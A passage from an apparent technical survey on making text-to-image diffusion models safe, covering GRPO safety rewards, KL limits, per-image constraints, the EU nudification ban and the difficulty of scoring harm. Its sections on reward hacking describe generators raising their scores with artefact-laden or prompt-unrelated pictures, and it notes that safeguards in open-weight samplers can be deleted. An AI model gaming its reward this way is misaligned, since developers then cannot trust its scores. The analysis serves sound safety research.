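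Across all seven I2P categories, the share of images flagged fell from 35.5% to 17.1%, but in the illegal category it rose from 10.2% to 19.8%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their data contain too few illegal scenes, which could explain why the share didn't fall but hardly why it nearly doubled. SLD, ESD-u and UCE also scored worse than the original model in that category, so the original's figure may be unusually low. The 17.1% average is also puzzling, because the separate test of $\lambda$ gives 22.1% for the same weight on the same benchmark.

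### Rewards for groups of fresh pictures

Both methods so far learn from pictures made before training began. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model draw new ones throughout. It treats denoising steps as decisions, as DDPO does, and for each prompt it samples a group of $G$ pictures and compares their rewards. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) gives the usual form of the comparison:

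$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

GRPO then updates the model much as DDPO does, including the clipping, with $A_i$ as the score of picture $i$. The group average replaces a second network that predicts rewards, so the developer doesn't need to train one.

With a yes-or-no safety reward, the model learns nothing from a group of pictures that all get the same reward. If one picture in a group of 16 is unsafe, it scores −3.9 and each safe picture scores 0.26. If all 16 are unsafe, as they usually would be for a very explicit prompt, every score is zero. A graded reward avoids this because some pictures in the group will be less explicit than others.

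Dividing by the group's own spread means that a group whose pictures are almost equally good gets updates as large as a group with one excellent picture and one terrible one. Flow-GRPO, a version for recent generators, centres the rewards within each prompt's group but divides by the spread of the whole batch, as *CANDOR* (2026) explains. Flow-GRPO still compares rewards only between pictures for the same prompt.

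### Safety as a direction

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, used GRPO for safety without training a cost model. Their reward relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into vectors so that a picture lies close to its caption. They used HPSv2, a version of CLIP tuned to human preferences. The reward takes four steps:

- Average the vectors of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and of three unsafe phrases, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, rescaled to length 1, is the safety direction $v$.
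- Check whether the prompt's vector $z_T$ points away from $v$. If it does, treat the prompt as unsafe.
- Shift the vector of an unsafe prompt to $z_T+\alpha v$, with $\alpha=0.5$, and rescale it to length 1.
- Reward each picture for the closeness of its own vector $z_I$ to the shifted prompt.

The generator still receives the original prompt, and only the reward uses the shifted prompt, so the model learns to respond to an explicit request with an image that fits a milder version of it.

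Multiplying out the reward shows how it relates to the other methods:

$$r=\frac{z_I^\top z_T+\alpha\,z_I^\top v}{\|z_T+\alpha v\|}$$

The denominator is the same for every picture of a prompt, so GRPO's normalisation removes it. This leaves a score for matching the prompt plus $\alpha$ times a score for safety, which is again a fixed penalty, with a weight of 0.5 and a safety cost of $-z_I^\top v$. In an invented example, an explicit picture might score 0.30 for the prompt and −0.20 for safety, and a milder one 0.25 and 0.05. The explicit picture scores higher without the shift, but with it the milder one scores 0.275 and the explicit one 0.20.

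The formula has no safety term for prompts that count as safe. "A summer evening at the beach" would probably count as safe, and then the reward would not specifically discourage the accidental nudity in 6 of 100 pictures. The paper's pseudocode, unlike its formula, shifts every prompt, which would close this gap.

The group fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on about 1,900 nudity prompts and more than 7,100 harmless ones about the number, colour and position of objects. It generated 16 pictures per prompt and trained for about 72 GPU hours. To measure safety, it counted exposed body parts, including feet and armpits, in pictures generated from the I2P prompts, and calculated the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as inappropriate. To measure quality, it used FID and GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement.

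| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Body parts detected | Inappropriate pictures | GenEval accuracy | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 646 | 48.9% | 42.1% | 37.4 |
| UCE | 182 | 31.3% | not reported | 37.4 |
| RECE | 66 | not reported | 38.4% | not reported |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 31 | 18.1% | 47.8% | 52.3 |

Training on nudity also reduced other kinds of harm. The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 46.3% to 17.3% for violence and from 59.5% to 14.6% for shocking content. A second version, called "Unsafe Anchor", reduced the number of detected body parts to 15 but left 33.4% of pictures inappropriate. The abstract reports the 15 detections alongside the 18.07% as though one model had achieved both.

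The GenEval gain should be discounted somewhat because the harmless training prompts resemble the test prompts. A model trained on the nudity prompts alone scored 44.1%, still slightly above the original. FID worsened, rising 40% on ordinary captions. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to training on synthetic pictures and regard it as a shift in distribution rather than a loss of visual quality. They may be right, but such a shift still matters to a developer who wants to preserve everything else the model did.

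### When the score improves and the pictures don't

The main objection to this approach is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without making better pictures, as DDPO's generator did when it wrote numbers into its animal pictures. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), the reward typically keeps rising late in training while the pictures develop artefacts and oversaturated colours. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a wide range of rewards and found that the model consistently exploited them by making unrealistic pictures full of artefacts that still scored highly.

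Kumar and colleagues showed that a safety reward can lower the unsafe score while damaging image quality. In one experiment, they used only nudity prompts and penalised every picture for resembling its prompt. The average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.9 to 167.5, and the pictures lost their colour and structure. The model had learned to draw pictures that resembled no prompt at all, a failure that a developer would miss by checking only the safety score. The steering reward reached an unsafe score of 0.002 with an FID of 98.5, because it also rewards the model for matching a milder version of the prompt.

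Diffusion-DPO is less exposed to reward hacking because it has no reward model to query during training, so training can't steer the generator toward new weaknesses in one. The generator can still learn an unintended difference between the images in its preference pairs. If the safe pictures in CoProV2 are more cheerful as well as less violent, a model can lower its loss by making everything cheerful. SC-DPO takes its labels from two learned scores, so mistakes in those scores carry over into the labels, but training can't uncover further mistakes to exploit.

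### How far a KL limit helps

The usual reply to this objection is to keep the model near its starting point. Flow-GRPO adds a KL penalty towards the reference model, as DPOK does. Such a penalty works best against exploits that the reference model hardly ever produces. If the reference model draws some kind of picture with probability $q$ and the new model draws it with probability $a$, their KL divergence is at least

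$$a\ln\frac{a}{q}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

Suppose, with invented rates, that the reference model produces a blank canvas once in 100,000 pictures and an oversaturated one once in 10. If training keeps the KL below 0.05 nats, roughly what it took to reduce unsafe pictures from 8% to 1%, blank canvases can make up at most 0.9% of the output. The share of oversaturated pictures can still roughly double, to about 21%. The limit therefore prevents a collapse but still allows the steady drift in style that people often see in practice.

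Explicit prompts are harder. If only one in a thousand of the original model's pictures is safe, even the closest safe model has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from it. A limit loose enough to permit that would also let the model answer about two-thirds of such requests with a blank canvas. The KL limit alone can't prevent this, so the reward or the preference pairs have to indicate which safe picture to draw.

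Kumar and colleagues report that their KL stayed below 0.05 throughout training, but their formula compares the current model with the one that drew the latest batch. Small changes between batches can still add up to a large one, as with CPO's trust region, and the rise in FID suggests that they did. The survey lists an alternative called DDRL, which adds the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$ from a dataset to the model. As in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, putting the model second penalises lost variety directly. Another method in the survey, GRPO-Guard, is based on the diagnosis that clipping, the other common way to limit changes to the model, fails in Flow-GRPO.

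### Fresh samples or fixed pairs

Kumar and colleagues' second reply is to train on the model's own latest pictures. AlignGuard's pairs come from the generator as it was before training, so they keep correcting its original mistakes after the model has stopped making them, and they miss any new ones. With fresh samples, the reward scores what the model draws now, including the odd results of its training.

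However, fresh samples can't repair a faulty reward, and each batch gives the model another chance to exploit the reward's weaknesses. The collapse under the negative reward happened during training on fresh samples. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* credits GDRO, a method that trains entirely on existing pictures, with avoiding the amplification of reward hacking that online training can cause. A developer with an unreliable reward may therefore be safer without fresh samples, even though they remedy the problem of outdated examples.

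The experiments don't show an advantage for either approach. Kumar and colleagues list AlignGuard at 19.8% inappropriate pictures, barely above the 18.1% for their own method, yet all five category rates they give for AlignGuard are above 20%. They also compare its nudity count on Stable Diffusion v2.1 with counts for other methods on v1.4. They expect fixed data to do worst at preserving image quality, but AlignGuard raised FID by 2% on Stable Diffusion v1.5, while SafeDiffusion-R1 raised it by 40% on v1.4. The two groups used different generators and test settings, so this doesn't prove that fixed pairs preserve quality better. A fair test would train the same generator both ways, using the same prompts and reward, which none of the three safety studies did.

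## The case for enforcing the limit on every image

Preference training makes unsafe pictures less likely, and a limit on the average permits them up to a stated rate, so neither approach rules any picture out. For some content, no rate is acceptable. A fake nude of a real woman, made without her consent, harms her, and harmless pictures made for other people don't offset that harm. If a service makes a million pictures a day, a limit of 0.01% on sexual images of children would allow 100 a day, and no company could publish such a policy. People who hold this view therefore want a constraint that applies to every image.

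### What the EU ban requires

The law already treats some images this way. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. They took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's two prohibitions. The first covers marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a "without right" defence under national law applies. Companies that break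 the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Accounts of the ban describe something narrower than these words, which, read literally, could cover any image generator that ever produces such a picture. When negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) distinguished systems marketed for creating this content from systems marketed without reasonable safety measures against it. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) likewise describes a duty to provide adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection.

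On these accounts, the law forbids the material, but whether the maker of a general image generator complies depends on its safeguards. One prohibited image wouldn't necessarily put the company in breach. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The standard for adequate safeguards is therefore still unsettled. The ban supports the aim of enforcing the limit on every image, but it doesn't require developers to prove that their models can never fail.

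### What zero tolerance means mathematically

Take the model that produces unsafe pictures 8% of the time. The closest model that never produces one keeps all the safe pictures in their old proportions:

$$p_0(x)=\begin{cases}p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)/0.92 & \text{if } x \text{ is safe}\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

Its KL divergence from the reference model is $\ln(1/0.92)\approx 0.083$ nats, only 0.031 more than a limit of 1% requires.

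A developer with a perfect detector could produce exactly this distribution without training, by discarding each unsafe picture and drawing again. That would take 1.09 draws per delivered picture on average.

A Lagrange multiplier never gets there. With a weight of $\lambda$ on a yes-or-no cost, the best model's unsafe share is

$$\frac{0.08\,e^{-\lambda}}{0.08\,e^{-\lambda}+0.92}$$

which is above zero for every finite $\lambda$.

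| Unsafe pictures | Weight needed | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.15 | 0.052 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.77 | 0.083 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11.37 | 0.083 |
| none | infinite | 0.083 |

After the first row, each tenfold reduction in the limit adds about 2.3 to the weight and very little to the distance. The condition that guarantees strong duality also fails when the limit is zero, because it requires a model whose share of unsafe pictures is strictly below the limit, and that share can't be negative.

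In training, the multiplier would keep rising because no batch can lower it. With the earlier learning rate of 20, and assuming training finds the best model in each round, the unsafe share after $k$ rounds is roughly $1/(20k)$. After 1,000 rounds, about one picture in 20,000 would still be unsafe.

Random sampling also prevents training from ruling out unsafe pictures. When every denoising step is a draw from a Gaussian, every possible latent has some probability, whatever the network's weights are, so training can only make an unsafe picture extremely rare. A developer who wants to rule it out has to check or change individual pictures as the model makes them.

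### Steering away from unsafe pictures

Early methods changed the direction of each denoising step. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, extends classifier-free guidance. Besides predicting the noise with and without the user's prompt $y$, the network predicts it for a text $s$ that lists unsafe concepts. The sampler then combines the three predictions:

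$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+w\Big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-m\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,s,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big)\Big]$$

The first difference in the brackets pulls the picture towards the prompt, and the second pushes it away from the unsafe concepts. The weight $m$ is set separately for each element of the latent and is zero wherever the prompt isn't leading towards those concepts. SLD doesn't set a limit on unsafe output or check finished pictures. In the AlignGuard comparison, it reduced the share of images flagged on I2P from 36% to 19%, which is useful but still far from zero.

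*Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method, which steers sampling away from a set of unsafe images instead of a list of words.

A short calculation gives the ideal strength of such a push. Let $u$ be the probability, given the current noisy latent, that the finished picture will be unsafe. The average finished picture is then a mixture of two averages:

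$$\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]=(1-u)\,\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t,\text{safe}]+u\,\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t,\text{unsafe}]$$

Rearranging gives the prediction that a denoiser for $p_0$, the closest model that is never unsafe, would make:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t,\text{safe}]=\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]+\frac{u}{1-u}\Big(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]-\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t,\text{unsafe}]\Big)$$

The strength of the push should be 0.087 when the chance of an unsafe picture is 8%, 1 when it is 50%, and 99 when it is 99%. A fixed strength is therefore too high for pictures that are probably harmless and too low for those almost certain to end up unsafe. As $u$ approaches 1, the strength grows without limit, which corresponds to the infinite weight in the table.

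### One corrected denoising step

A sampler can test each intermediate image and correct it until it meets the limit, instead of steering by a general direction. Projected diffusion models, an earlier method, replace the noisy image after each step with the nearest image that meets the limit. This doesn't work directly in Stable Diffusion, which denoises latents, because nobody can specify which latents correspond to permitted images.

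Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, solve this problem by working backwards through the decoder. They write the limit as a function $g$ that is zero for a permitted picture and grows as the picture moves away from the permitted set. The decoder $\mathcal{D}$ is differentiable, so the sampler can calculate how a small change to the latent would change $g$. One corrected step works as follows:

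- The network takes its usual denoising step and produces a latent $z'$.
- The decoder turns $z'$ into a picture, and $g$ measures the violation.
- If the violation is above a tolerance, the sampler moves the latent $z$, which starts at $z'$, a short way downhill on the function below.
- The sampler repeats the move until the violation is within the tolerance, then continues with the next denoising step.

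$$F(z)=g\big(\mathcal{D}(z)\big)+\frac{1}{2\kappa}\big\|\mathcal{D}(z)-\mathcal{D}(z')\big\|^2$$

The second term keeps the corrected picture close to the one that the network proposed, and a larger $\kappa$ allows a larger correction.

In a toy example, the picture is a single brightness value, the decoder doubles the latent, and the limit on brightness is 0.5. The denoising step produces $z'=0.45$, so the brightness is 0.9 and the violation is 0.4. With $\kappa=1$ and a learning rate of 0.05, the first move lowers the latent to 0.35 and the violation to 0.2. The second lowers the violation to 0.04. The third lowers the brightness to 0.41, slightly more than necessary, and the correction ends.

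The correction needs no training and leaves the denoising network and the decoder unchanged. It does add computation during sampling, because each step of the correction requires running the decoder and calculating gradients through it.

### From porous materials to Mickey Mouse

Zampini and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, the model generated microscope images of porous materials, and the constraint fixed the number of dark pixels, which represent pores. A Stable Diffusion model given the target porosity only through its prompt came within 10% of the target in 31.6% of images. The corrected model matched the target exactly.

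The sampler can always construct a picture with the right number of pores, because sorting the pixels by brightness shows which ones to change. It can do this again after the final decoding. The paper attributes this guarantee to convexity, but the set of permitted pictures isn't convex. In a convex set, every mixture of two permitted pictures is also permitted, whereas averaging two pictures with pores in different places can change the number of pores.

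In the second problem, the model designed materials that deform in a required way under pressure. Only an external simulator could check the result, and it provided no gradients, so the group estimated them by running it on ten slightly altered copies of each design. After five rounds of correction, 5% of the designs were physically invalid, compared with 20% for an earlier specialised method and 55% for a model guided by its prompt. The corrections took about two and a half minutes per design.

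The third problem is closest to safety. The group fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of two cartoon mice, Jerry and Mickey Mouse, and treated Mickey as protected by copyright. A classifier trained to tell them apart was more than 87% accurate on new pictures. Whenever the classifier rated an early, half-denoised picture as probably Mickey, the sampler moved the picture's features towards the average of the Jerry pictures until they were close enough. Denoising then continued without further correction.

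The model still drew Mickey in 10% of pictures, compared with 33% when the group used only conditioning to prevent it. FID rose slightly, from 61.2 to 65.1, and most of each picture outside the figure stayed the same. This is a good result for a method that doesn't retrain the generator, but some pictures still break the limit. Zampini and colleagues say the 10% failure rate matches what they would expect from the classifier's accuracy.

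The test was also easier than preventing nudity or violence, because it involved only two kinds of picture and the sampler always had an acceptable target. For a request that is explicit throughout, the developer would first have to decide what the corrected picture should show.

### Training through the sampling process

Corrections during sampling can damage the result, because they push the latent into states that the network never saw in training. *Integration Matters* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated balls bouncing in a box. A method that applied corrections only during sampling eliminated all overlaps between balls, but with 50 denoising steps it made them jitter. The largest sudden change in their energy was about 100 times that of real trajectories. With 200 steps, the jitter almost disappeared, since the sampler could spread the correction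 over more small moves. Developers who use few steps to save time would therefore see more distortion.

Ordinary fine-tuning with a constraint has a different weakness, because it usually starts from real examples with noise added. Real examples obey the rules, so when there is little noise, the network's predictions obey them too and the constraint has almost no effect on training. During sampling, however, the model's early mistakes can persist into the last steps, where it has not been trained to correct them.

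Liang and colleagues therefore train the model on its own samples. They run the whole denoising process from pure noise, measure violations in the final sample, and send the gradient back through every step. The ordinary denoising loss on real data keeps the samples realistic. The method increases the weight on violations as they become rarer. A Lagrange multiplier would instead fall once the average was below the limit.

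The method was applied to driving, where a model predicts the next three seconds of traffic from the previous second. At one German merging site, it was compared with correction during sampling (MPGD) and with DPOK.

| Method | Off the road | Collisions | Average position error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.03% | 0.42% | 0.20 |
| MPGD | 3.78% | 0.29% | 0.19 |
| DPOK | 5.45% | 0.03% | 3.45 |
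| Training through sampling | 0.30% | 0.00% | 0.18 |

The new method comes much closer to zero without making the predicted routes less accurate. But it doesn't replace correction during sampling, because the trained model still uses a constraint gradient at every denoising step. Liang and colleagues suggest that a later network could learn to work without that gradient.

The theory guarantees full compliance with the constraint only as the noise level approaches zero and the weight on violations grows without bound. A real sampler stops at a small positive noise level, so the weight stays finite, and 0.30% of the predictions still left the road.

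Nobody knows yet how well this method would work for images, which Liang's group leaves to future work. It assumes that all the real data obey the constraint, which is reasonable for recorded traffic but false for images collected from the web. So an image developer would first have to remove the unsafe images from the data used for the denoising loss.

### What the guarantee covers

A per-image limit guarantees only that each picture passes the constraint function. That is enough for porosity, because the function counts the pores directly. For harm, the function is a classifier. If it missed 5% of unsafe pictures in the 8% example, then even after the sampler discarded every flagged picture, about 1 in 230 of those left would be unsafe.

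Under the EU ban, whether a realistic nude of an identifiable adult is lawful also depends on that person's consent, which no classifier can determine from the pixels. A developer can block all such pictures, which is stricter than the law, or check consent outside the generator. Consent is irrelevant to child sexual abuse material, so a rule against all of it matches the law more closely.

Correcting a picture by following a classifier's gradient can change the classifier's verdict without changing the content, a problem that a filter doesn't have. The correction is a search for the smallest change that gets the picture past the classifier, and people who attack classifiers run the same kind of search. Later denoising steps may wash out such changes, but a developer shouldn't rely on this. A safer design would check the finished picture with a second classifier that played no part in the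 correction, and withhold the picture if that classifier flagged it.

With that final check, the developer can promise that no user will receive a picture that the second classifier flags. The developer could make the same promise with a plain filter, which takes much less computation. The main reason to correct pictures during sampling is therefore that the user gets an acceptable picture instead of a blank. Discarding and redrawing also achieves this for the beach request, but for an explicit prompt that yields one safe picture in a thousand, it would take 1,000 attempts on average.

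All of this assumes that the developer controls the sampler. Users can't remove a correction or a final check from a model that runs on a company's own servers, but someone who downloads an open model can, because the sampler is ordinary code outside the network. Zampini's method leaves the network unchanged, so deleting the correction restores the original rate of unsafe pictures. Liang's method also changes some of the weights, so part of its effect might survive. AlignGuard's merged weights are harder to undo, but they make unsafe pictures rarer without eliminating them. Developers therefore can't enforce a limit on every image once they release a model's weights.

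## Whether harm in a single image can be scored

Constraints, safety rewards and per-image limits all need a number or a verdict for each image. If that score is wrong, the model is trained toward the wrong target, even if the multiplier works well. Scores are fairly reliable for content that people can see and name, such as exposed genitals, but much less reliable for hate or self-harm. When the harm depends on who is in the image or why someone made it, no score based on the image alone can be right every time.

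### Similarity, classifiers and judges

The simplest score measures how close a picture is to a fixed list of concepts. Stable Diffusion's safety filter turns the finished picture into a CLIP vector, compares it with stored vectors for phrases such as "nude" and "porn", and blocks the picture if any similarity exceeds a threshold. The list has 20 concepts according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a test of image safety classifiers, and 17 according to Ruan and colleagues. The safety direction in SafeDiffusion-R1 is similar, but it is a single direction instead of a list.

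This method needs no labelled pictures, and adding a concept only requires writing a phrase. But similarity only measures how closely an image is associated with a concept, so a marble statue, an anatomical drawing and a pornographic photograph may all lie close to "nude".

A trained classifier learns the boundary between safe and unsafe pictures from labelled examples. NudeNet learned from real photographs and has 18 labels for nudity-related content. Q16, another common classifier, learns two vectors in CLIP's space, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones, and checks which is closer to a given picture. Researchers usually count a picture as unsafe when its score passes a cut-off, but they choose different cut-offs. For NudeNet, *SafeVision* (2025) uses 0.5, while Ruan and colleagues use 0.6. *SafeVision* also tests a weapon detector and counts any picture containing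 a weapon as unsafe, so a harmless picture of a sword in a museum would count too.

The third option is a vision-language judge, a general model given the picture and written instructions. It can apply a policy that nobody has trained a classifier for, but its answers depend on how the instructions are worded. Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V with three prompts and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe pictures found with the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe (1 is perfect). Simply asking it to classify the picture scored 0.61. Adding definitions of unsafe content raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71.

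Judges are also slow and expensive to use during training. GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and $20 per 1,000 pictures. Kumar and colleagues' method would generate 144,000 pictures in one pass through its prompts, and scoring them at that rate would take five days and cost $2,880. Newer open judges avoid the fee but still need far more computation than a small classifier. A developer can save most of this time, money and computation by having a judge label a set of pictures once and training a small scoring model on the labels.

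### SC-DPO's cost model

To build the cost model for SC-DPO, Ruan and colleagues collected 15,000 harmful prompts, partly from a database of real users' prompts, and generated images for them with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL. They made 80,000 pairs by matching these images with one another and with randomly chosen clean images. They used GPT-4o to pick the more harmful image in each pair, and each image was also labeled harmful or harmless.

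The cost model consists of a large CLIP image encoder, whose weights stay frozen, and a small trainable layer, called an adapter, that turns the encoder's output into one number. With the signs corrected, the main loss is the one that Safe RLHF used for chatbots, with an added weight of $\eta=100$ on the classification part. For a more harmful picture $x$ and a less harmful one $x'$, with labels $s$ and $s'$ of $+1$ for harmful and $-1$ for harmless, it reads

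$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x)-C(x')\big)-\eta\Big[\log\sigma\big(s\,C(x)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s'\,C(x')\big)\Big]$$

If two harmful pictures have costs of 2 and 1, the ranking term adds 0.31 to the loss and the classification terms add 44. The loss therefore depends far more on whether each picture's cost is on the correct side of zero than on whether the two costs are in the right order.

For pairs in which both pictures are harmless, the group adds an anchoring term that keeps the costs close to $\mu$, the average cost of harmless pictures:

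$$\big(C(x)-\mu\big)^2+\big(C(x')-\mu\big)^2$$

SC-DPO needs this anchoring because harmless pictures usually differ little in reward, so a difference in cost could override what people prefer. Suppose a beach with swimmers has a reward of 21.0 and a cost of −1, and an empty beach has a reward of 20.8 and a cost of −4. SC-DPO subtracts 0.15 times the cost from the reward, which gives combined scores of 21.15 and 21.40, so training would favour the empty beach although both pictures are harmless. If anchoring moves the costs to −2.4 and −2.6, the scores become 21.36 and 21.19, and training would favour the beach with swimmers.

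The anchor also removes most of the difference in cost between harmless pictures. For a pair whose costs differ by $g$, the ranking term widens the gap with a force of $\sigma(-g)$, and the anchor narrows it with a force of at least $g$. The two balance at a gap of about 0.4, which changes the combined score by only 0.06. Ruan and colleagues wanted the model to compare the potential harm of two safe pictures. It can still rank them, but it gives a suggestive picture that GPT-4o barely accepts as harmless almost the same cost as a picture of a bowl of fruit.

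Two signs in the paper's equations are wrong. The ranking term is missing a minus sign, so minimising it would give the more harmful picture the lower cost. The classification terms, which are correct and heavily weighted, would still separate harmful pictures from harmless ones, but the order within each group would be reversed. The anchoring term has an extra minus sign, which would push the costs of harmless pictures away from $\mu$. Since the square grows faster than the other terms, the total loss would have no minimum. The paper's text describes both terms as doing the opposite, so the errors are probably misprints, like the missing minus sign in SC-DPO's training loss.

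A bigger problem is that the SC-DPO paper's experiments test only the retrained generator and don't measure how often the cost model is right. Dai and colleagues did report accuracy for Safe RLHF's cost models. SC-DPO's cost model learned from a single judge, GPT-4o, so it can also reproduce GPT-4o's mistakes.

### What the pixels leave out

A photograph of a naked body can illustrate a skin disease in a medical textbook, and a similar one can be a sexual image of a woman who never agreed to it. Moderation policies try to separate such cases with exceptions. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) flags exposed genitals or female nipples but exempts medical or educational images, as well as nudity that is part of a cultural custom or a sport such as sumo. Labels and arrows on a diagram help a judge recognise the medical exception, but a plain clinical photograph may contain no such clue.

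Policies also contradict one another. One in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) prohibits nudity in social media posts even when it is artistic and has no sexual intent. Another, for videos, in *SafeLens* (2026), accepts artistic nudity and breastfeeding. A painting of a nude would violate the first policy but not the second. Even with a better classifier, a developer therefore has to choose a policy before a harm score means anything.

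SC-DPO's cost model takes only the picture as input, while Safe RLHF's takes both the question and the answer. The difference matters when a picture is harmful only because of its prompt. For example, the definition of hate that Qu and colleagues use includes comparing groups of people to animals. If someone asks for a picture of an ethnic group and the generator draws rats, the picture is harmless without the prompt. A cost model that also takes the prompt as input could detect the harm, but users could then influence the score, for example by calling every explicit request a medical illustration. A developer could use both kinds of score and block a picture if either is too high.

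Identity is even harder to score. A developer could compare faces with a list of celebrities, but it has no reference photographs of most private individuals. A realistic face that matches no celebrity could belong to one of them or to nobody. The prompt doesn't show whether the person depicted consented, since a user can claim consent without having it.

Stereotyping may not appear in any single image. Suppose a generator draws 100 pictures for the prompt "a doctor" and 95 of them show men. Each picture is unobjectionable, so a per-image score finds nothing wrong, and a per-image limit can't fix the imbalance. An average constraint can. If $f(x)$ is 1 for a picture of a man and 0 otherwise, the developer can require

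$$0.4\le\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big]\le0.6$$

for that prompt. This is an ordinary pair of average constraints, much like those that protected the scarce classes in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*. But $f$ isn't a harm score, because a picture of a male doctor is no more harmful than one of a female doctor. Somebody also has to decide which characteristics to balance and what the right proportions are.

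### Content that developers can't lawfully collect

Researchers can't build a cost model for child sexual abuse material in the usual way. Ruan and colleagues generated and labelled thousands of harmful pictures, but doing the same here would produce illegal material. Qu and colleagues state that their dataset contains no images that are illegal to view or own.

The problem also affects training, because methods that learn from the model's newly generated images, whether with a multiplier or with GRPO, would need the model to produce the forbidden content to learn to avoid it. Preference pairs also need an example of that content.

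A developer can avoid training on illegal images by combining two classifiers, one trained to score sexual content in pictures of adults and the other to score apparent age in ordinary photographs. But each classifier would then be applied to pictures unlike those it was trained on, and the developer would have no lawful test set for measuring the combination's errors. A stricter alternative is to forbid all nudity and sexual content, which removes the need to judge age in sexual pictures but also excludes medical and artistic images that contain nudity.

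### One number for different harms

A single safety cost scores a beheading, a nude and a racist caricature on the same scale. SC-DPO's training data can pair any two of these, and GPT-4o labels which is worse. People may well disagree with its label, and the cost model doesn't record that disagreement.

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank pictures by harm, the size of each cost would still matter. The model closest to the original that stays within the cost limit multiplies each picture's original probability by $e^{-\lambda C}$, where $C$ is the picture's cost, and then rescales. With $\lambda=1$, a picture with a cost of 1 keeps 37% of its original probability before rescaling, and a picture with a cost of 3 keeps 5%. If a cost model gives nudity a 1 and gore a 3, training cuts the probability of gore by a factor more than seven times as large as the factor for nudity.

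Rankings are a weak basis for harm scores. Under the ranking loss, a difference of 1 between two pictures' scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the judge will call the higher-scoring picture more harmful. The difference therefore measures how consistently the judge ranks one picture as more harmful, not how much more harmful it is. If the judge, GPT-4o, always ranks a punch above a push, the ranking loss keeps widening the gap between their scores, even if people consider the punch only slightly worse.

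Scoring each kind of harm separately avoids most of the difficulty of comparing them. According to *SafeVision*, Microsoft's Azure moderation service gives separate severity scores for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A constrained method can give each score its own threshold and multiplier, so nobody has to decide how much nudity equals how much gore. The developer still has to set each threshold and make the severity levels meaningful within each category.

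### How far people agree

No scorer can match human judgment better than people agree with each other. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If two annotators each call half the pictures unsafe, they agree on 50% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.47 would then mean they agree on about 74% of the pictures, and 0.83 would mean about 92%.

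Three of the *UnsafeBench* researchers labelled nearly 13,000 pictures from the web and an online gallery of AI-generated images, using written definitions of 11 categories of unsafe content. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.47.

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts agreed with an average kappa of 0.83 on 300 pairs of images and texts. But they judged whether a picture clearly showed a named concept and whether a rewritten prompt had removed it, not whether the picture was harmful. An image generator made the pictures from vivid prompts meant to depict the concept, so there were probably fewer borderline cases than in a collection from the web. With only 30 pairs per category, small differences between categories mean little.

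People can sometimes agree on harm itself. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe with a kappa of 0.786. Agreement depends on the pictures, the instructions and the people, so a developer can't rely on an agreement figure from another dataset.

Annotators from different groups also disagree systematically. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people to rate on a five-point scale how harmful they found a generated picture and how harmful others would find it. Ratings differed significantly between ethnic groups, though the gaps were smaller when people rated the harm to others. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher average harm scores than men on both questions. One explanation it offers is that women and non-White annotators are more sensitive to harm in the kinds of image that more often depict them.

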